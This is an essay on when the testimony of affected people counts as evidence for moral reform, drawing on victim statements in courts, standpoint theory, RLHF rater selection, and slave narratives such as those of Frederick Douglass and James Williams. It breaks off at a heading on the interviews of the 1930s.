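# Testimony of Affected People as Evidence for or against Moral Reform

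## What it means to treat affected people as witnesses

The testimony of affected people is what those who live under a social practice say about it. It has played a part in many moral reforms. People who had escaped from slavery described it to audiences who had never seen a plantation. Women campaigned both for and against their right to vote. In the early 1970s, gay activists told American psychiatrists that homosexuality was not an illness. Both reformers and their opponents have quoted such testimony, since affected people often disagree and some defend the practice that others want to end.

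A reform claim says that an existing practice is wrong and should end, or that a new one is right and should begin. Treating affected people as witnesses means using what they say as evidence of whether a reform claim is true, much as a court uses a bystander's account of a collision. A witness can be honest and well placed and still be mistaken, so the hearer has to decide how far to believe each part of the testimony. How reliable affected people were as witnesses in past disputes is relevant to present disputes, and to companies that train AI models on human moral judgments and must decide whose judgments to collect.

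### Reports and verdicts

An affected person can report what others did to them, when, and under what rules. They can also describe what the treatment was like. Both are first-hand reports. A moral judgment that the practice is right or wrong is a different kind of testimony. People combine all three in ordinary speech ("they locked us in at night, it was terrifying, nobody should be allowed to do that"), and a listener may believe the first two claims and reject the third.

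Criminal courts routinely separate a victim's account of a crime and its effects from her opinion on the sentence. Suppose a burglar breaks into a house while the owner sleeps upstairs. The owner can tell the court what the burglar took, and that she has not slept through a night since. She may also think he deserves five years in prison. In its guidance *Victim Personal Statement*, the UK government invites victims to explain how a crime has affected them physically, emotionally, financially or in any other way. The Sentencing Council, which writes guidelines for judges in England and Wales, tells courts to take that statement into account before passing sentence. The same guidance says that the opinions of victims and their close relatives on what the sentence should be "are not relevant".

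There are good reasons for the rule. The owner knows her own fear better than anyone, but the right sentence also depends on the burglar's circumstances and on what other burglars have received, and she has no special knowledge of either. If judges followed victims' wishes, the sentence for the same burglary would depend on how forgiving the victim was. Even on the effects of the crime, where she does have authority, the court checks her account. The Sentencing Council requires evidence of those effects to come in a formal witness statement or an expert's report, which the defence must see before sentencing.

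Other courts set different limits on what victims may say. In death penalty cases, the U.S. Supreme Court lets relatives describe what a murder did to the family. An earlier ruling, *Booth*, had barred both these descriptions and relatives' opinions about the defendant and the appropriate sentence, and the Court explained in *Bosse v. Oklahoma* (2016) that it had never reconsidered the ban on opinions. In California, by contrast, the San Bernardino County District Attorney's *Victim Impact Statement* lists an "opinion or suggestion on the sentence" among the things a victim should include. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records a House of Lords proposal to loosen the English rule by letting victims say "anything they wish about the defendant", within the limits of lawful speech. The court would have to disregard prejudicial comments, so the proposal would not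 change what judges may act on.

The example is an imperfect model for moral reform, because a sentencing judge applies an existing law, whereas in a dispute over reform the law itself is in question and the people deciding often benefit from it. Reports and verdicts are also less independent than the court's rule implies. A burglary's seriousness depends partly on the harm it does, so the owner's report is already evidence about the sentence. Her verdict might still add something after the court has heard her full report, if some of what she knows is hard to put into words. This is one of the points on which philosophers disagree in debates about deference, which means accepting a judgment because of who made it, without having worked it out oneself.

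### Who counts as affected, and for how much

An affected person is someone who is subjected to a practice or whose legal standing the practice determines. The second condition covers cases such as voting, where the law excluded women without anyone doing anything to them on polling day.

Political theorists often use a wider notion. The "all-affected principle" rests on the intuition, as Warren (2017) describes it in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, that each person should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their life. Fung and Gray present the principle as an alternative to theories that begin from a fixed body of citizens in a fixed territory. However, it is hard to decide who counts as affected. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, rejects both the version that includes everyone a state's policies affect and the main alternative,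 which includes everyone any possible decision might affect. He would include those affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that the state has the legal authority and the capacity to take.

Even under that version, slaveholders would count as affected by abolition, since anyone could foresee that they would lose by it. The narrower definition excludes them because slavery was something they did to other people. A drawback is that it also excludes some people who know a practice closely, such as the hearing parents of a deaf child or a nurse on a ward where surgeons sterilized patients. Their testimony may still be good evidence, but it is evidence from observers.

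A weighting rule is any rule that counts the views of affected people for more than those of others. It may only break ties, or it may ignore everyone else's views entirely. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby examine a closely related criterion from voting theory, under which a person's voting weight on a decision rises in proportion to how much it affects her interests compared with its effect on others. They also examine a criterion from Goodin and Tanasoca that gives everyone the same total voting power and lets each person divide it among decisions, so that people can use more of it where they have more at stake.

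These are mainly proposals about fair shares of power. A person may deserve a larger vote on a decision that could ruin her even if she judges it badly. Treating her as a witness, however, is justified only if her view is more likely to be correct or contains information that other people's views lack. This is easy to show for first-hand reports, which most people already give extra weight without calling it a rule. Extending that extra weight to moral verdicts is controversial.

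### Reasons to trust the affected more, or less

Standpoint theory gives one reason to take that step. It holds that people in a subordinate social position can come to know things about it that others tend to miss. The political philosopher Nancy Hartsock and the philosopher of science Sandra Harding helped develop it from the Marxist idea that workers are better placed than owners to understand how an economy runs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* borrows an example from Terri Elliot, in which one person walks up to a building and sees an entrance, while a wheelchair user sees a stack of stairs and no ramp.

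Defenders of the theory reject critics' claim that it grants such knowledge automatically to every member of a group. For Harding a standpoint "is an achievement" that a group reaches through shared political struggle, whereas anyone can have a perspective just by opening their eyes. If Harding is right, witnesses who have organized and argued about their situation may understand it better than a random sample of the group does, but they may also be less typical of the group.

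Adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wishes to the few options they have, are a reason for caution about testimony. The social theorist Jon Elster's model is the fox in the fable, who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes the process, on Elster's account, as an unconscious response to the discomfort of wanting what one cannot get. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worry more about people who give up claims on their own behalf under deprivation. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* draws this contrast in discussing young people who had turned down higher education. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that any wise defence of universal norms will treat some existing preferences as a bad basis for social policy.

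Elster made this point against utilitarians who judge a society by how far it satisfies people's wants. By that measure the fox loses nothing when others keep the grapes, although his exclusion is the reason he stopped wanting them. Applied to testimony, the idea gives a hearer grounds to doubt people who say they are content with very little, but few grounds to doubt people who complain, since their wishes have evidently not adapted to their circumstances. It also gives little reason to doubt what people say about how they are treated, since a wife who has stopped minding that she cannot own property still knows that she cannot. The idea is easy to abuse, because anyone who dislikes what a group says about its own life can attribute it to adaptation. Disabled people who report that their lives go well often get this response.

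A hearer commits testimonial injustice when prejudice about a speaker's group leads them to give the speaker less credibility than they deserve. The philosopher Miranda Fricker named it, and her *Testimonial Injustice* (2007) illustrates it with the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury in Alabama convicts Tom Robinson, a black man, against evidence that plainly clears him. She reads the jurors as sincere but unable to believe Robinson because prejudice has so thoroughly shaped how they perceive him. She excludes innocent mistakes, such as when an ethicist discounts a colleague's view on ethics because a website led her to think he was a medical doctor.

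Fricker's remedy is for hearers to give a speaker the credibility warranted by the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. This supports restoring credibility that prejudice took away, but does not by itself support giving the speaker's testimony more weight than that of an equally well-placed outsider. A rule that gives it extra weight needs a further argument, whether from standpoint theory or the historical record.

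### When a group says nothing

Testimony can be weak or missing. It is weak when people speak but a hearer has reason to put little trust in the result, perhaps because only a handful spoke, or because a master or a doctor was listening. How far a hearer can trust testimony depends heavily on how it was elicited, including who asked, in what setting, and what the speaker risked by answering. Testimony is missing when there is none to assess. A weighting rule can make weak testimony count for more, but it has no effect where testimony is missing.

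A group may be silent because its members agree with the practice, because someone prevents them from speaking (by law, by threat or by keeping them illiterate), or because nobody has asked them. Defenders of the practice have an interest in the first explanation. *Meanings of Silence in Democratic Theory and Practice* argues for distinguishing types of political silence, and that some of them benefit democracy. People who could speak may choose not to for reasons unrelated to consent, for instance because they expect speaking to achieve nothing. The Sentencing Council has a sensible default for its own setting: a victim need not make a statement, and the court should draw no conclusion if she makes none. Silence is evidence of agreement only where people could have objected safely, knew that they could, and had a listener who wanted to know their view.

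Fricker calls it "pre-emptive" testimonial injustice when prejudice keeps people from being asked. Discussing her work, Medina notes that whether a group is asked depends heavily on context, and that almost every group is asked about something. For example, a master might ask an enslaved cook about dinner every day but never about slavery.

Fricker's lecture *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* discusses a real case, the police investigation into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager whom a white gang stabbed in London in April 1993. His friend Duwayne Brooks, also black, was with him and was the chief witness. According to the official inquiry, on which Fricker draws, the one senior officer present before the ambulance came did not try to find out from Brooks what had happened. Brooks did tell officers some of what he knew, but they mistook his distress for hostility and failed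 to follow up his information. He knew where the attackers had last been, but nobody suggested using him in the search. *Think Interview*, by Fricker and Law, discusses a more extreme version, in which the hearer registers a person's words so little that it is as if the person had said nothing. Historians face a similar difficulty when officials wrote down only what they thought worth hearing, because a lack of recorded complaints does not prove that nobody complained.

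### Raters and the training of AI models

The same questions arise when companies train AI models on human judgments. Developers train or test a model using the judgments of raters, people paid or recruited to judge texts or AI outputs. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne 2026) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning with human feedback, in four steps. Raters rank several of a language model's answers to the same prompt, for example from least to most harmful. If several raters have judged an answer, the developer combines their judgments, often by majority. The developer then uses the results to build a reward model, a program that scores any new answer, and finally adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A few people's preferences about a few answers thus shape the replies to a vast number of prompts that no rater saw. If the question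 is whether a drug dose is correct, disagreement among raters means that someone is mistaken, and the developer can look for better-informed raters. On a moral question with no agreed answer, the developer cannot check which raters are right, so changing the raters may change what the model learns to treat as right.

Some developers have a model do the ranking according to written principles. This removes the raters from that step, but someone still has to choose the principles.

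The choice of raters can shape the results before any rating begins. Coyne points to the OpenAI team that trained InstructGPT in 2022, which screened out prospective raters partly for agreeing too rarely with the researchers, with a soft threshold of 75 percent. Majority voting can then exclude the minority views that remain. If one rater in ten belongs to the group that an insult targets, and the other nine see no harm in it, the combined label is "harmless". The make-up of the pool also has measurable effects on the trained model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) compared models trained on feedback from different demographic groups. Models trained on women's feedback produced less toxic text than those trained on men's (a pooled difference of 0.035), and models trained on liberals' feedback scored higher on emotional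 awareness than those trained on conservatives' (0.049), though these differences do not establish which group judged better.

Coyne holds that raters can stand in for the developers, provide evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. He thinks that where harm is an independent fact, standpoint theory supports a diverse pool of raters, because outsiders often cannot anticipate how a decision will hurt someone. But where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, he argues that developers should not treat raters' judgments as evidence.

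If that is correct, it limits how far affected raters can serve as witnesses on moral questions. But such questions are hard to recognize at the time. In the United States in the 1840s, educated people disagreed persistently about whether slavery was wrong. Coyne could reply that slavery's defenders were not being reasonable, but a developer choosing raters then would have had no neutral way to establish this. Few people now believe that nothing settled the question, and this later agreement makes it possible to check what the witnesses said.

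## Slave narratives and Frederick Douglass

A slave narrative is an account of life in slavery, written or dictated by someone who lived it. In the United States before the Civil War, enslaved people had few other ways to put evidence before the public. Southern law barred Black people, enslaved or free, from testifying against white people in court, though they could testify against one another. Several northern states had similar rules.

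Frederick Douglass, the most famous of the narrators, escaped from Maryland in 1838. While he was still a slave in Baltimore, white apprentices at a shipyard beat him badly as dozens of white carpenters looked on. According to *Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass, an American Slave* (1845), Hugh Auld, his owner's brother, took him to a magistrate and showed his injuries. The magistrate replied that he could not act unless a white man would testify, and none would. Douglass's word counted for nothing, even though a victim's account of an assault normally carries the most weight.

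Former slaves took their evidence to readers and lecture audiences. *Black Message/White Envelope* (Sekora, 1987) counts nearly 100 narratives published separately as broadsides, pamphlets or books between about 1760 and 1863. Abolitionist periodicals printed well over 400 shorter accounts from about 1830 on, some only a paragraph long. In 1863 a government commission interviewed former slaves and printed about fifty of their stories as evidence that new laws were needed. At least 67 more book-length accounts followed between the end of the Civil War and 1900, and government interviewers collected a much larger set in the 1930s.

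Most of the earliest slave narratives were written for purposes other than attacking slavery. Briton Hammon's (1760), usually considered the first by an American slave, tells of shipwreck and captivity and ends with his happy return to his master. Abolitionists found better models in Britain. Olaudah Equiano wrote his own life story and published it in London in 1789, and a New York edition followed within two years. Mary Prince, who had been a slave in Bermuda and Antigua, dictated hers in London, and the campaigner Thomas Pringle published it in 1831 to turn English opinion against slavery.

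Dictation made it hard for readers to tell whose words they were reading. Prince calls her time with her first mistress "the happiest period of my life" and immediately explains that she was too young to understand what being a slave meant. The explanation may be hers, or it may come from someone who feared that readers would draw the wrong conclusion.

American abolitionists wanted former slaves to testify because slavery's defenders disputed the facts. Stuart Anderson-Davis, in the Frederick Douglass Papers' *New North Star* (2023), quotes James Henry Hammond, a slaveholder and governor of South Carolina, who wrote in 1844 that the chains and lashes British abolitionists wept over "have no existence but in the imagination". A listener in Massachusetts could not easily check this claim. The American Anti-Slavery Society had called at its first convention, in 1833, for former slaves to work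 as travelling lecturers, because it believed most northerners would not otherwise hear the victims' side.

### How abolitionists checked and vouched for witnesses

The process usually began with questions, and by about 1837, Sekora writes, white abolitionists had a standard list. They asked for the names, dates and places of the speaker's family and owners, and about work, food, punishments, the owner's religion, and how and why the speaker had escaped. The answers helped them find good lecturers and gave them details to check later. They had reason to be careful, since antislavery papers regularly reported people who posed as fugitives. Wingert explains in *A “Doubtful Character”* that the vigilance committees that helped runaways in New York and Boston trained their members to notice discrepancies that might expose a fraudster after money or an agent of the slaveholders.

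If a former slave's answers proved reliable, someone then had to write the story down. "Written by Himself" on a title page meant that the former slave had done so. The phrase also challenged the belief of many white readers that Black people were incapable of writing a good book. The former slave did not always work without help, however. George White's narrative of 1810, the first by an American-born slave to bear the phrase, adds "and Revised by a Friend".

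Sponsors then added material of their own. A typical book opened with a portrait of the narrator, letters about his character and a preface by a white abolitionist. One man who introduced Henry Bibb's narrative said that he had watched Bibb write parts of it. Thomas Price, who helped Moses Roper prepare his narrative, assured the public that Roper had "stood the ordeal of the most severe examination". openDemocracy's *Slave narratives from the past* links the spread of such prefaces in the 1830s and 1840s to slaveholders' claims that the narratives were fiction. Some narratives were in fact fiction, usually written by supporters of abolition.

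The last safeguard was to include details that a stranger could check. In 1838 and 1839, for example, a Maine newspaper printed the recollections of an anonymous runaway from South Carolina. He said that the slave trader who sold his brother lived in a little white house in King Street, Charleston, on the right-hand side as you come in from the country.

Some of these safeguards were better evidence than others. A minister in Boston could testify that a man was sober and told the same story every time, but he had never seen the plantation. Only the names and places let a sceptic check the story against evidence that came from neither the narrator nor his sponsors.

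The standard questions also made the narratives alike. Sekora finds that the topics on the list became the episodes of the books. Narrators also read one another's work, and at least five eighteenth-century narratives share a scene in which the hero holds a book to his ear and waits for it to speak. The fact that so many narrators discuss whippings and rations therefore proves little. Their agreement about how owners whipped and fed people is better evidence, because interviewers asked about these things without dictating the answers. Even so, an interviewer looking for cruelty will tend to publish accounts from people who can describe it.

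Abolitionists knew that hostile readers would distrust their witnesses. In 1839 the American Anti-Slavery Society published *American Slavery As It Is*, compiled by Theodore and Angelina Weld. They had searched southern newspapers for accounts of punishments in southerners' own words, which slaveholders could hardly call abolitionist inventions.

Black writers also published without this supervision. David Walker's *Appeal to the Colored Citizens of the World* (1829) attacked schemes to deport free Black people and defended violent resistance. Abolition Seminar's *Slave Narratives and Protest Pamphlets* notes that pamphleteers like Walker were more independent of white editors than many narrators were, and so covered more subjects. In 1847, a national convention of Black Americans called for a press "wholly controlled by colored men", including its compositors and pressmen.

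### The *Narrative of James Williams*

In 1838, the American Anti-Slavery Society used most of these safeguards for the first slave narrative it published, and they failed. James Williams, a fugitive, met abolitionists in New York that January. The poet John Greenleaf Whittier took down his story, and the book was published by February 15, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Narrative of James Williams*. Whittier wrote in the preface that the slave had spoken for himself, and several white professional men vouched for Williams's intelligence and candour. The society mailed a copy to every member of Congress, as Ashton (2014) reports in *Re-collecting Jim*.

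Williams described himself as a favoured house servant in Virginia. He said his master took him to Alabama with about 200 other slaves, promised to bring him home, and then left him there under a drunken overseer named Huckstep. Huckstep made him whip his fellow slaves. When Huckstep ordered 250 lashes for him, Williams ran into the woods and made his way north on foot.

By late March J. B. Rittenhouse, who edited a newspaper in the Alabama county where Williams had placed the plantation, was attacking the book in print. He wrote that no one called Huckstep lived there, that no slaveholder of the name Williams gave had recently moved in, and that no group of 200 slaves had suddenly arrived. He also disputed the book's dates and distances. The society began its own investigation, but Williams had left for England on his friends' advice, and nobody could find him. Whittier still believed the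 story "in the main", but he thought that, tactically, the cause needed "no support of a doubtful character". On October 25 the society stopped selling the book. It conceded that Williams had made false statements but did not accept that the whole account was a fraud.

Most later scholars were harsher and doubted that the author had ever been a slave. In an annotated edition of *Narrative of James Williams, an American Slave*, Trent (2013) finally identified him from runaway advertisements, court cases, census records and estate inventories. Wingert describes Trent's findings.

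| | The book of 1838 | Trent's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Name | James Williams | Shadrach Wilkins |
| Home in Virginia | Powhatan County | Essex County |
| Place of slavery in Alabama | Greene County | Dallas County |
| Reason for going to Alabama | His master tricked him | His owner sold him after a plot to poison a neighbouring planter, for which two other slaves hanged |
| Escape | Overland from Alabama in 1837 | From Alabama in October 1835, and again, by steamboat from New Orleans, in January 1837 |

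Between the two escapes, Williams had worked with a white confidence man, James B. White. They travelled as master and slave, and White would sell him, help him escape and sell him again elsewhere. They shared the money. The scheme collapsed in Baltimore in April 1836, when White sold him to a slave trader and Williams confessed.

Rittenhouse was therefore right that the people he looked for did not exist in his county, but the sceptics were wrong to conclude that Williams had never been a slave. Ashton calls the core of the story true, while Wingert says that Williams fabricated much of it. Both can be right if the core is that he had been a slave in Virginia and Alabama and had escaped. Williams drew some passages from life, such as his weeks alone in hiding, but he invented the story of a faithful servant betrayed by his master, which suited what an antislavery audience wanted to hear.

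Documenting the American South's *Narrative of James Williams, an American Slave* cites the literary scholar William Andrews, who argues that the abolitionists could not check Williams's facts and could test only whether he was believable. He was, but that did not establish that his story was true. He also had strong reasons to lie about the details that might have confirmed it, because a fugitive's best evidence was also the most dangerous for him to give. With his real name and county, an owner could have traced him, and abolitionists could have discovered the poisoning case and the swindles.

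The anonymous runaway in Maine began publishing his recollections in August 1838, in the middle of the scandal. Ashton looked for the trader's house in property records and found that a James L. Ross, known as Major Ross, had bought one on the correct side of King Street in 1831. She then found an advertisement from December 1837 in which a John Fogle offered fifty dollars for information about a runaway called Jim. It listed Jim's previous owners just as the narrative does. Sponsorship was a poor guide to accuracy here, since the anonymous account has held up well while the book backed by a famous poet was largely false.

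The affair led abolitionists to choose narrators more carefully, write longer prefaces and hold former slaves more closely to the bare facts of their lives, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama. Douglass joined the abolitionists three years later.

### Doubts about Douglass

Douglass gave his first speech to a largely white antislavery convention on Nantucket in August 1841. William Lloyd Garrison, editor of the antislavery newspaper the *Liberator*, was there, and he and his colleagues hired Douglass as a travelling lecturer. For safety, Douglass did not reveal his former name, his owner's name, or the state and county he came from.

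Douglass's employers wanted little from him except his story. In *My Bondage and My Freedom* (1855), his second autobiography, he recalled an organizer named John Collins telling him, "Give us the facts, we will take care of the philosophy." Collins was in effect asking for first-hand reports and reserving the moral verdict for white speakers. Douglass grew tired of repeating the same story every night. He was reading a good deal and thinking of new arguments, and he wanted to denounce slavery as well as describe it.

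As Douglass became a better speaker, listeners began to doubt that he had ever been a slave, saying that he did not look, talk or act like one. Some colleagues advised him to go back to his simple story and sound less educated than he was, so that audiences would believe him. Finkenbine (2000), in *Douglass, Frederick*, quotes one who thought it "better to have a little of the plantation" in his speech.

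Much of this disbelief was testimonial injustice. Listeners assumed that a slave could not be eloquent, and concluded that an eloquent man could not have been a slave. Only a poor speaker could then be a credible witness, and he would have been less able to explain what he knew. But people also had a reason for doubt other than prejudice. By Douglass's own account, they complained that he would not say where he came from, who his master was or how he had escaped. After the James Williams case, and with impostors known to be about, it was reasonable to want such details from any stranger.

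In his *Narrative* of 1845, Douglass gave his former name, Frederick Bailey, and named his owner, Thomas Auld of St. Michaels, Maryland. He also named Edward Covey, a farmer Auld had hired him out to, who had a reputation for breaking difficult slaves. He accused an overseer, Austin Gore, of shooting dead a slave called Demby. He left out how he had escaped, because others might need the same route.

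In his preface, Garrison vouched for all this in the usual way, declaring the book "essentially true in all its statements" and, if anything, short of the reality. He also addressed whether one man's experience could stand for others', writing that Douglass's lot had not been especially hard and that people generally agreed slaves were treated less cruelly in Maryland than in Georgia, Alabama or Louisiana.

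When Douglass named Auld in his book, he also let Auld know where to find him. In his preface to the Dublin edition, he explained to Irish readers that the Constitution allowed an owner to drag an escaped slave back from any state in the Union. He had sailed in August 1845 partly to be away while the book was causing excitement, and he stayed abroad until British supporters had bought his freedom.

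Later that year A. C. C. Thompson, a white man who had lived near Covey's farm, attacked the book in a Delaware newspaper under the heading "Falsehood Refuted". He said he had known the author as Frederick Bailey, an ordinary and unlearned slave who could not possibly have written such a book. He also defended the characters of several men whom Douglass had accused. The *Liberator* reprinted the piece in December. *Douglass’ Reply to A. C. C. Thompson’s ‘Letter from Frederick Douglass’* (Hardy-Butler, 2018) is an edition of the exchange as an Ohio newspaper printed it, with a summary of the Maryland laws of the time.

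Douglass answered from Scotland and thanked Thompson. For years people had accused Douglass of never having been a slave, and now a white Marylander with no sympathy for him had confirmed that he had been one, and that he had been on Covey's farm. Thompson also claimed that the man he knew as Bailey could not have written the book. Douglass replied that Thompson had known him as a slave, and that he had changed a great deal in seven years of freedom.

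Thompson's letter is stronger evidence for the *Narrative* than anything in Garrison's preface, because Thompson wanted to discredit the book and accidentally confirmed part of it. The letter settled only who Douglass was and where he had lived. Readers still had only Douglass's word against that of Covey's and Gore's friends on whether the two men had done what he said. An acquaintance who thinks well of an overseer is a weak witness to how he behaves in the fields, and Maryland law would have kept any enslaved onlookers from contradicting the overseer in court.

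Historians have since checked much of the background. The Frederick Douglass Papers' notes to *A Few Facts and Personal Observations of Slavery*, his 1846 speech at Ayr, trace his relatives through Maryland records, including an 1826 inventory of the slaves of Aaron Anthony, his first owner. One of his best-known accusations, that Thomas Auld had turned Douglass's old grandmother out to die alone, was wrong. He made it in an open letter in 1848 and withdrew it the following year after learning that Auld had taken her in. He had not witnessed what happened to her, so the mistake shows the risk of relying on a witness for events after he left.

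The proof of Douglass's identity did not satisfy everyone. When he returned to Massachusetts in 1847, hostile newspapers were still attacking him, and one writer called him a "negro imposter".

The publication of the *Narrative* did not settle who should do the philosophy either. In the 1848 letter, Douglass explained to Auld why he had been entitled to run away. "I am myself; you are yourself; we are two distinct persons, equal persons," he wrote, and in leaving he had taken only what was his. This argument does not depend on his having been a slave, so a reader could accept it without trusting him, and Collins could have made it from the same platform. Audiences were less strict than Collins about keeping fugitives to the facts. People repeatedly asked Lewis Clarke, who had escaped from Kentucky, whether it had been right to run away without paying anything for himself.

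### What effect the testimony had

The *Narrative* came out in May 1845 and had sold about 4,590 copies by the time Douglass sailed for Britain. By Finkenbine's estimate, British and American readers bought over 30,000 copies in its first five years, and publishers brought out French, German and Dutch translations. A reviewer, Ephraim Peabody, thought all the theoretical arguments about slavery were "feeble, compared with these accounts of living men". But Peabody was one sympathetic reader, and sales figures do not measure how many buyers changed their minds. The most widely read attack on slavery was a novel by a white woman, Harriet Beecher Stowe. *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852) drew on slave narratives, and in its first year in the United States it sold about ten times as many copies as Douglass's book had sold in five.

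Testimony could also strengthen people's existing convictions. Garrison had been publishing the *Liberator* for ten years when he heard Douglass at Nantucket, and he wrote that he had never hated slavery "so intensely as at that moment".

Douglass's speaking tour of Britain and Ireland offers the fullest record of how audiences responded. He made over 300 appearances in nineteen months, often speaking for about two hours, and hundreds of newspaper articles followed. He reasoned that public opinion kept slavery going and that condemnation from abroad would shame Americans into ending it. "I expose slavery in this country, because to expose it is to kill it," he told a London audience in 1846. The British abolitionist George Thompson credited him with reaching tens of thousands of people in England who had never felt anything about slavery.

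Anderson-Davis is more sceptical than most historians of the tour. Most of the newspapers that covered Douglass already opposed slavery, and editors who disagreed tended to ignore him. *The Times*, the most important paper in the country, did not report any of his speeches. Douglass's most specific demand also failed. The Free Church of Scotland had accepted about $9,000 from Presbyterian churches in the American South, many of which had slaveholders among their members or clergy. Douglass joined a loud campaign to make the Free Church return the money, but it kept the donations.

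Historians also depend on those friendly newspapers for most of what they know about his speeches and how audiences received them, and reporters shortened and reworded what he said. No one measured public opinion before and after the tour. Anderson-Davis argues that the tour's real influence on British attitudes became visible only during the American Civil War, about fifteen years later. That may be so, but by then the British public had also read Stowe and heard many other speakers.

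British listeners were an easy audience in one respect. Parliament had abolished slavery in the colonies in 1833, and Catherine Clarkson wrote in August 1846 that there was "no pro-slavery party here". She worried that people thought Britain had done enough by paying to free its own slaves. So Douglass's success in Britain is evidence that a former slave could make sympathetic people care about a distant wrong, but it is weak evidence of whether he could have persuaded a planter or a northern merchant who dealt in cotton.

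His hardest moments on the tour came in Ireland, where famine was beginning, and had little to do with his credibility. People asked him whether slavery existed there too. American defenders of slavery liked the comparison because they claimed that planters looked after their workers better than British employers did. Douglass replied at Limerick that slavery consisted "not in taking away a man's property, but in making property of him", however well or badly the owner behaved. His experience no doubt helped him see this distinction and gave him standing to insist on it to people facing famine, but the distinction was a point about law that his listeners could check for themselves.

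### Who became a narrator

Roughly three million people were slaves in the United States in the 1840s. Those who wrote separately published narratives were a tiny and unusual group among them. Most had escaped, and a few had bought their freedom. Fugitives came disproportionately from the border states, which were close to free soil, and less often from the cotton plantations of the Deep South. Sekora lists fifteen lecturers who became authors, and Ellen Craft is the only woman among them.

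Abolitionists narrowed the group further. One of Garrison's correspondents recommended hiring Black agents "if suitable ones can be found", and suitability meant good manners and clear speech as well as a good story. Sponsors tried to cover every slave state and every main kind of labour, and they welcomed unusual escapes, such as that of Henry Box Brown, who escaped by having himself posted in a crate. They were less interested in material that complicated the case against slavery, and Williams evidently understood this when he left out the poisoning plot.

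It is hard to say whether this selection makes slavery look better or worse than it was. People may have run away because their owners were crueller than average, in which case the narratives exaggerate how bad slavery usually was. But those who suffered most were often in the places that were hardest to leave, and some did not survive. Douglass could read, had lived in a city and had worked at a skilled trade, which made it easier for him to escape and to describe slavery.

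How the narrators were selected hardly matters for some claims. One reliable witness is enough to show that an owner could lawfully sell a child away from its mother, and statutes and bills of sale confirm this. To estimate how often owners did so, a historian needs plantation records or a broader sample of witnesses. Selection matters most for the narrators' judgment of slavery itself. Nearly all of them condemned it, but people who had risked their lives to escape would be expected to, and their books cannot show how many of those still on the plantations agreed.

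## Claims that enslaved people were content

Defenders of slavery claimed to know what the people still on the plantations thought. Hammond, a former governor, wrote *Slavery in the Light of Political Science* as a letter to the British abolitionist Thomas Clarkson in January 1845, a few months before Douglass's *Narrative* appeared. He called American slaves "the happiest three millions of human beings on whom the sun shines". His evidence was mostly their behaviour. The slave population grew at least as fast as the white one, which he took as a sign of comfort. He said that suicide and insanity were almost unknown among slaves, and that he could remember only one case of each. He also said he had known slaves who gave up their families rather than leave their master.

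Nehemiah Adams, a Boston minister, looked like a less partisan witness. He had helped draft a protest by New England clergymen against extending slavery to Kansas and Nebraska, and then spent three months in the South for an invalid's health. He wrote in *A South-Side View of Slavery* (1854) that he had expected to find "the whole black population cowed down". Instead, the men unloading baggage at Savannah were joking, and people smiled and greeted him in the street. He thought the greetings were unforced because he was "an entire stranger". He also thought slavery did harm, and gave two chapters to what he called its revolting features, including auctions.

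Adams also went to slaves' religious meetings. He heard them sing about the chains of Satan, and concluded that sin troubled them more than slavery did. Once, alone in the woods with a man mending a fence, he asked whether the man would like to be free. The man thought for a moment and answered, "I want to be free from my sins". According to Adams, tens of thousands felt the same way. But the man had not said that he wanted to remain a slave. He was talking to a white minister, and a pious answer could not get him into trouble.

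In *Cannibals All!* (1857), the Virginia writer George Fitzhugh called slaves "the happiest, and, in some sense, the freest people in the world". He argued that their masters looked after them for life and that they could sleep without worrying about the next day. He did not propose to ask them, writing that "Masters dare not take the vote of slaves, as to their government" because slaves would vote for constant holidays.

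Hammond's letter also contains much evidence against his own claim. He wrote that slaveholders had to rely "more and more on the power of fear", and he blamed the abolitionists for this. He defended laws against teaching slaves to read by arguing that abolitionist writings would encourage them to cut their owners' throats. He said that owners rarely used chains, except on slaves who ran away. Most slaves never ran away, but that is poor evidence of consent when owners chained the people who tried to leave. Hammond accepted what slaves said about their condition only when it was favorable, and he dismissed runaways' accounts of cruelty as invention, for which he thought Africans had a special talent.

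### Douglass's replies

Douglass had answered much of this nine years before Adams's book came out. In the *Narrative*, he describes Colonel Lloyd, a Maryland planter who owned so many slaves that he did not know them all by sight. Lloyd met a black man on the road and asked whom he belonged to. "To Colonel Lloyd," the man said. Lloyd asked whether the colonel treated him well. The man, who did not recognize him, said no, and that he had too much work but enough food. Two or three weeks later, an overseer told the man that Lloyd was selling him to a Georgia trader for finding fault with his master. He never saw his family again.

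Douglass heard this story from others, so some of the details may be wrong. The story still undermines Adams's reasoning, because slaves who had heard it would have been careful with strangers, who might be the owner or know him. Douglass adds that slaveholders sent spies to find out what their slaves thought, and that slaves had a saying, "a still tongue makes a wise head". When asked, they almost always said they were contented and their masters were kind.

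Douglass thought fear only partly explained why slaves praised their masters. While he was a slave, people had often asked him whether he had a kind master, and he could not remember ever saying no. He did not consider this a complete lie, because he was comparing his master with other slaveholders nearby. Some slaves were even proud of their masters. When Lloyd's slaves met those of a neighbour, Jacob Jepson, they argued about whose master was better, and the argument usually ended in a fight. Both groups cursed their masters at other times. A slave who praised his master to a visitor might therefore have been sincere, but he was comparing his master with others, and his praise did not show whether he wanted a master at all.

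Douglass was astonished to meet northerners who thought that slaves sang because they were happy. "Slaves sing most when they are most unhappy," he wrote, comparing them to a castaway singing on a desert island. He based this on his own experience, but he also says that the songs he heard on Lloyd's plantation expressed both great joy and great sadness. Singing alone was therefore weak evidence of whether enslaved people were content, and a listener had to understand the songs. Douglass says that he did not fully understand them while he was a slave, "within the circle". This fits Harding's view that people do not gain a standpoint automatically from their social position.

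### The interviews of the 1930s

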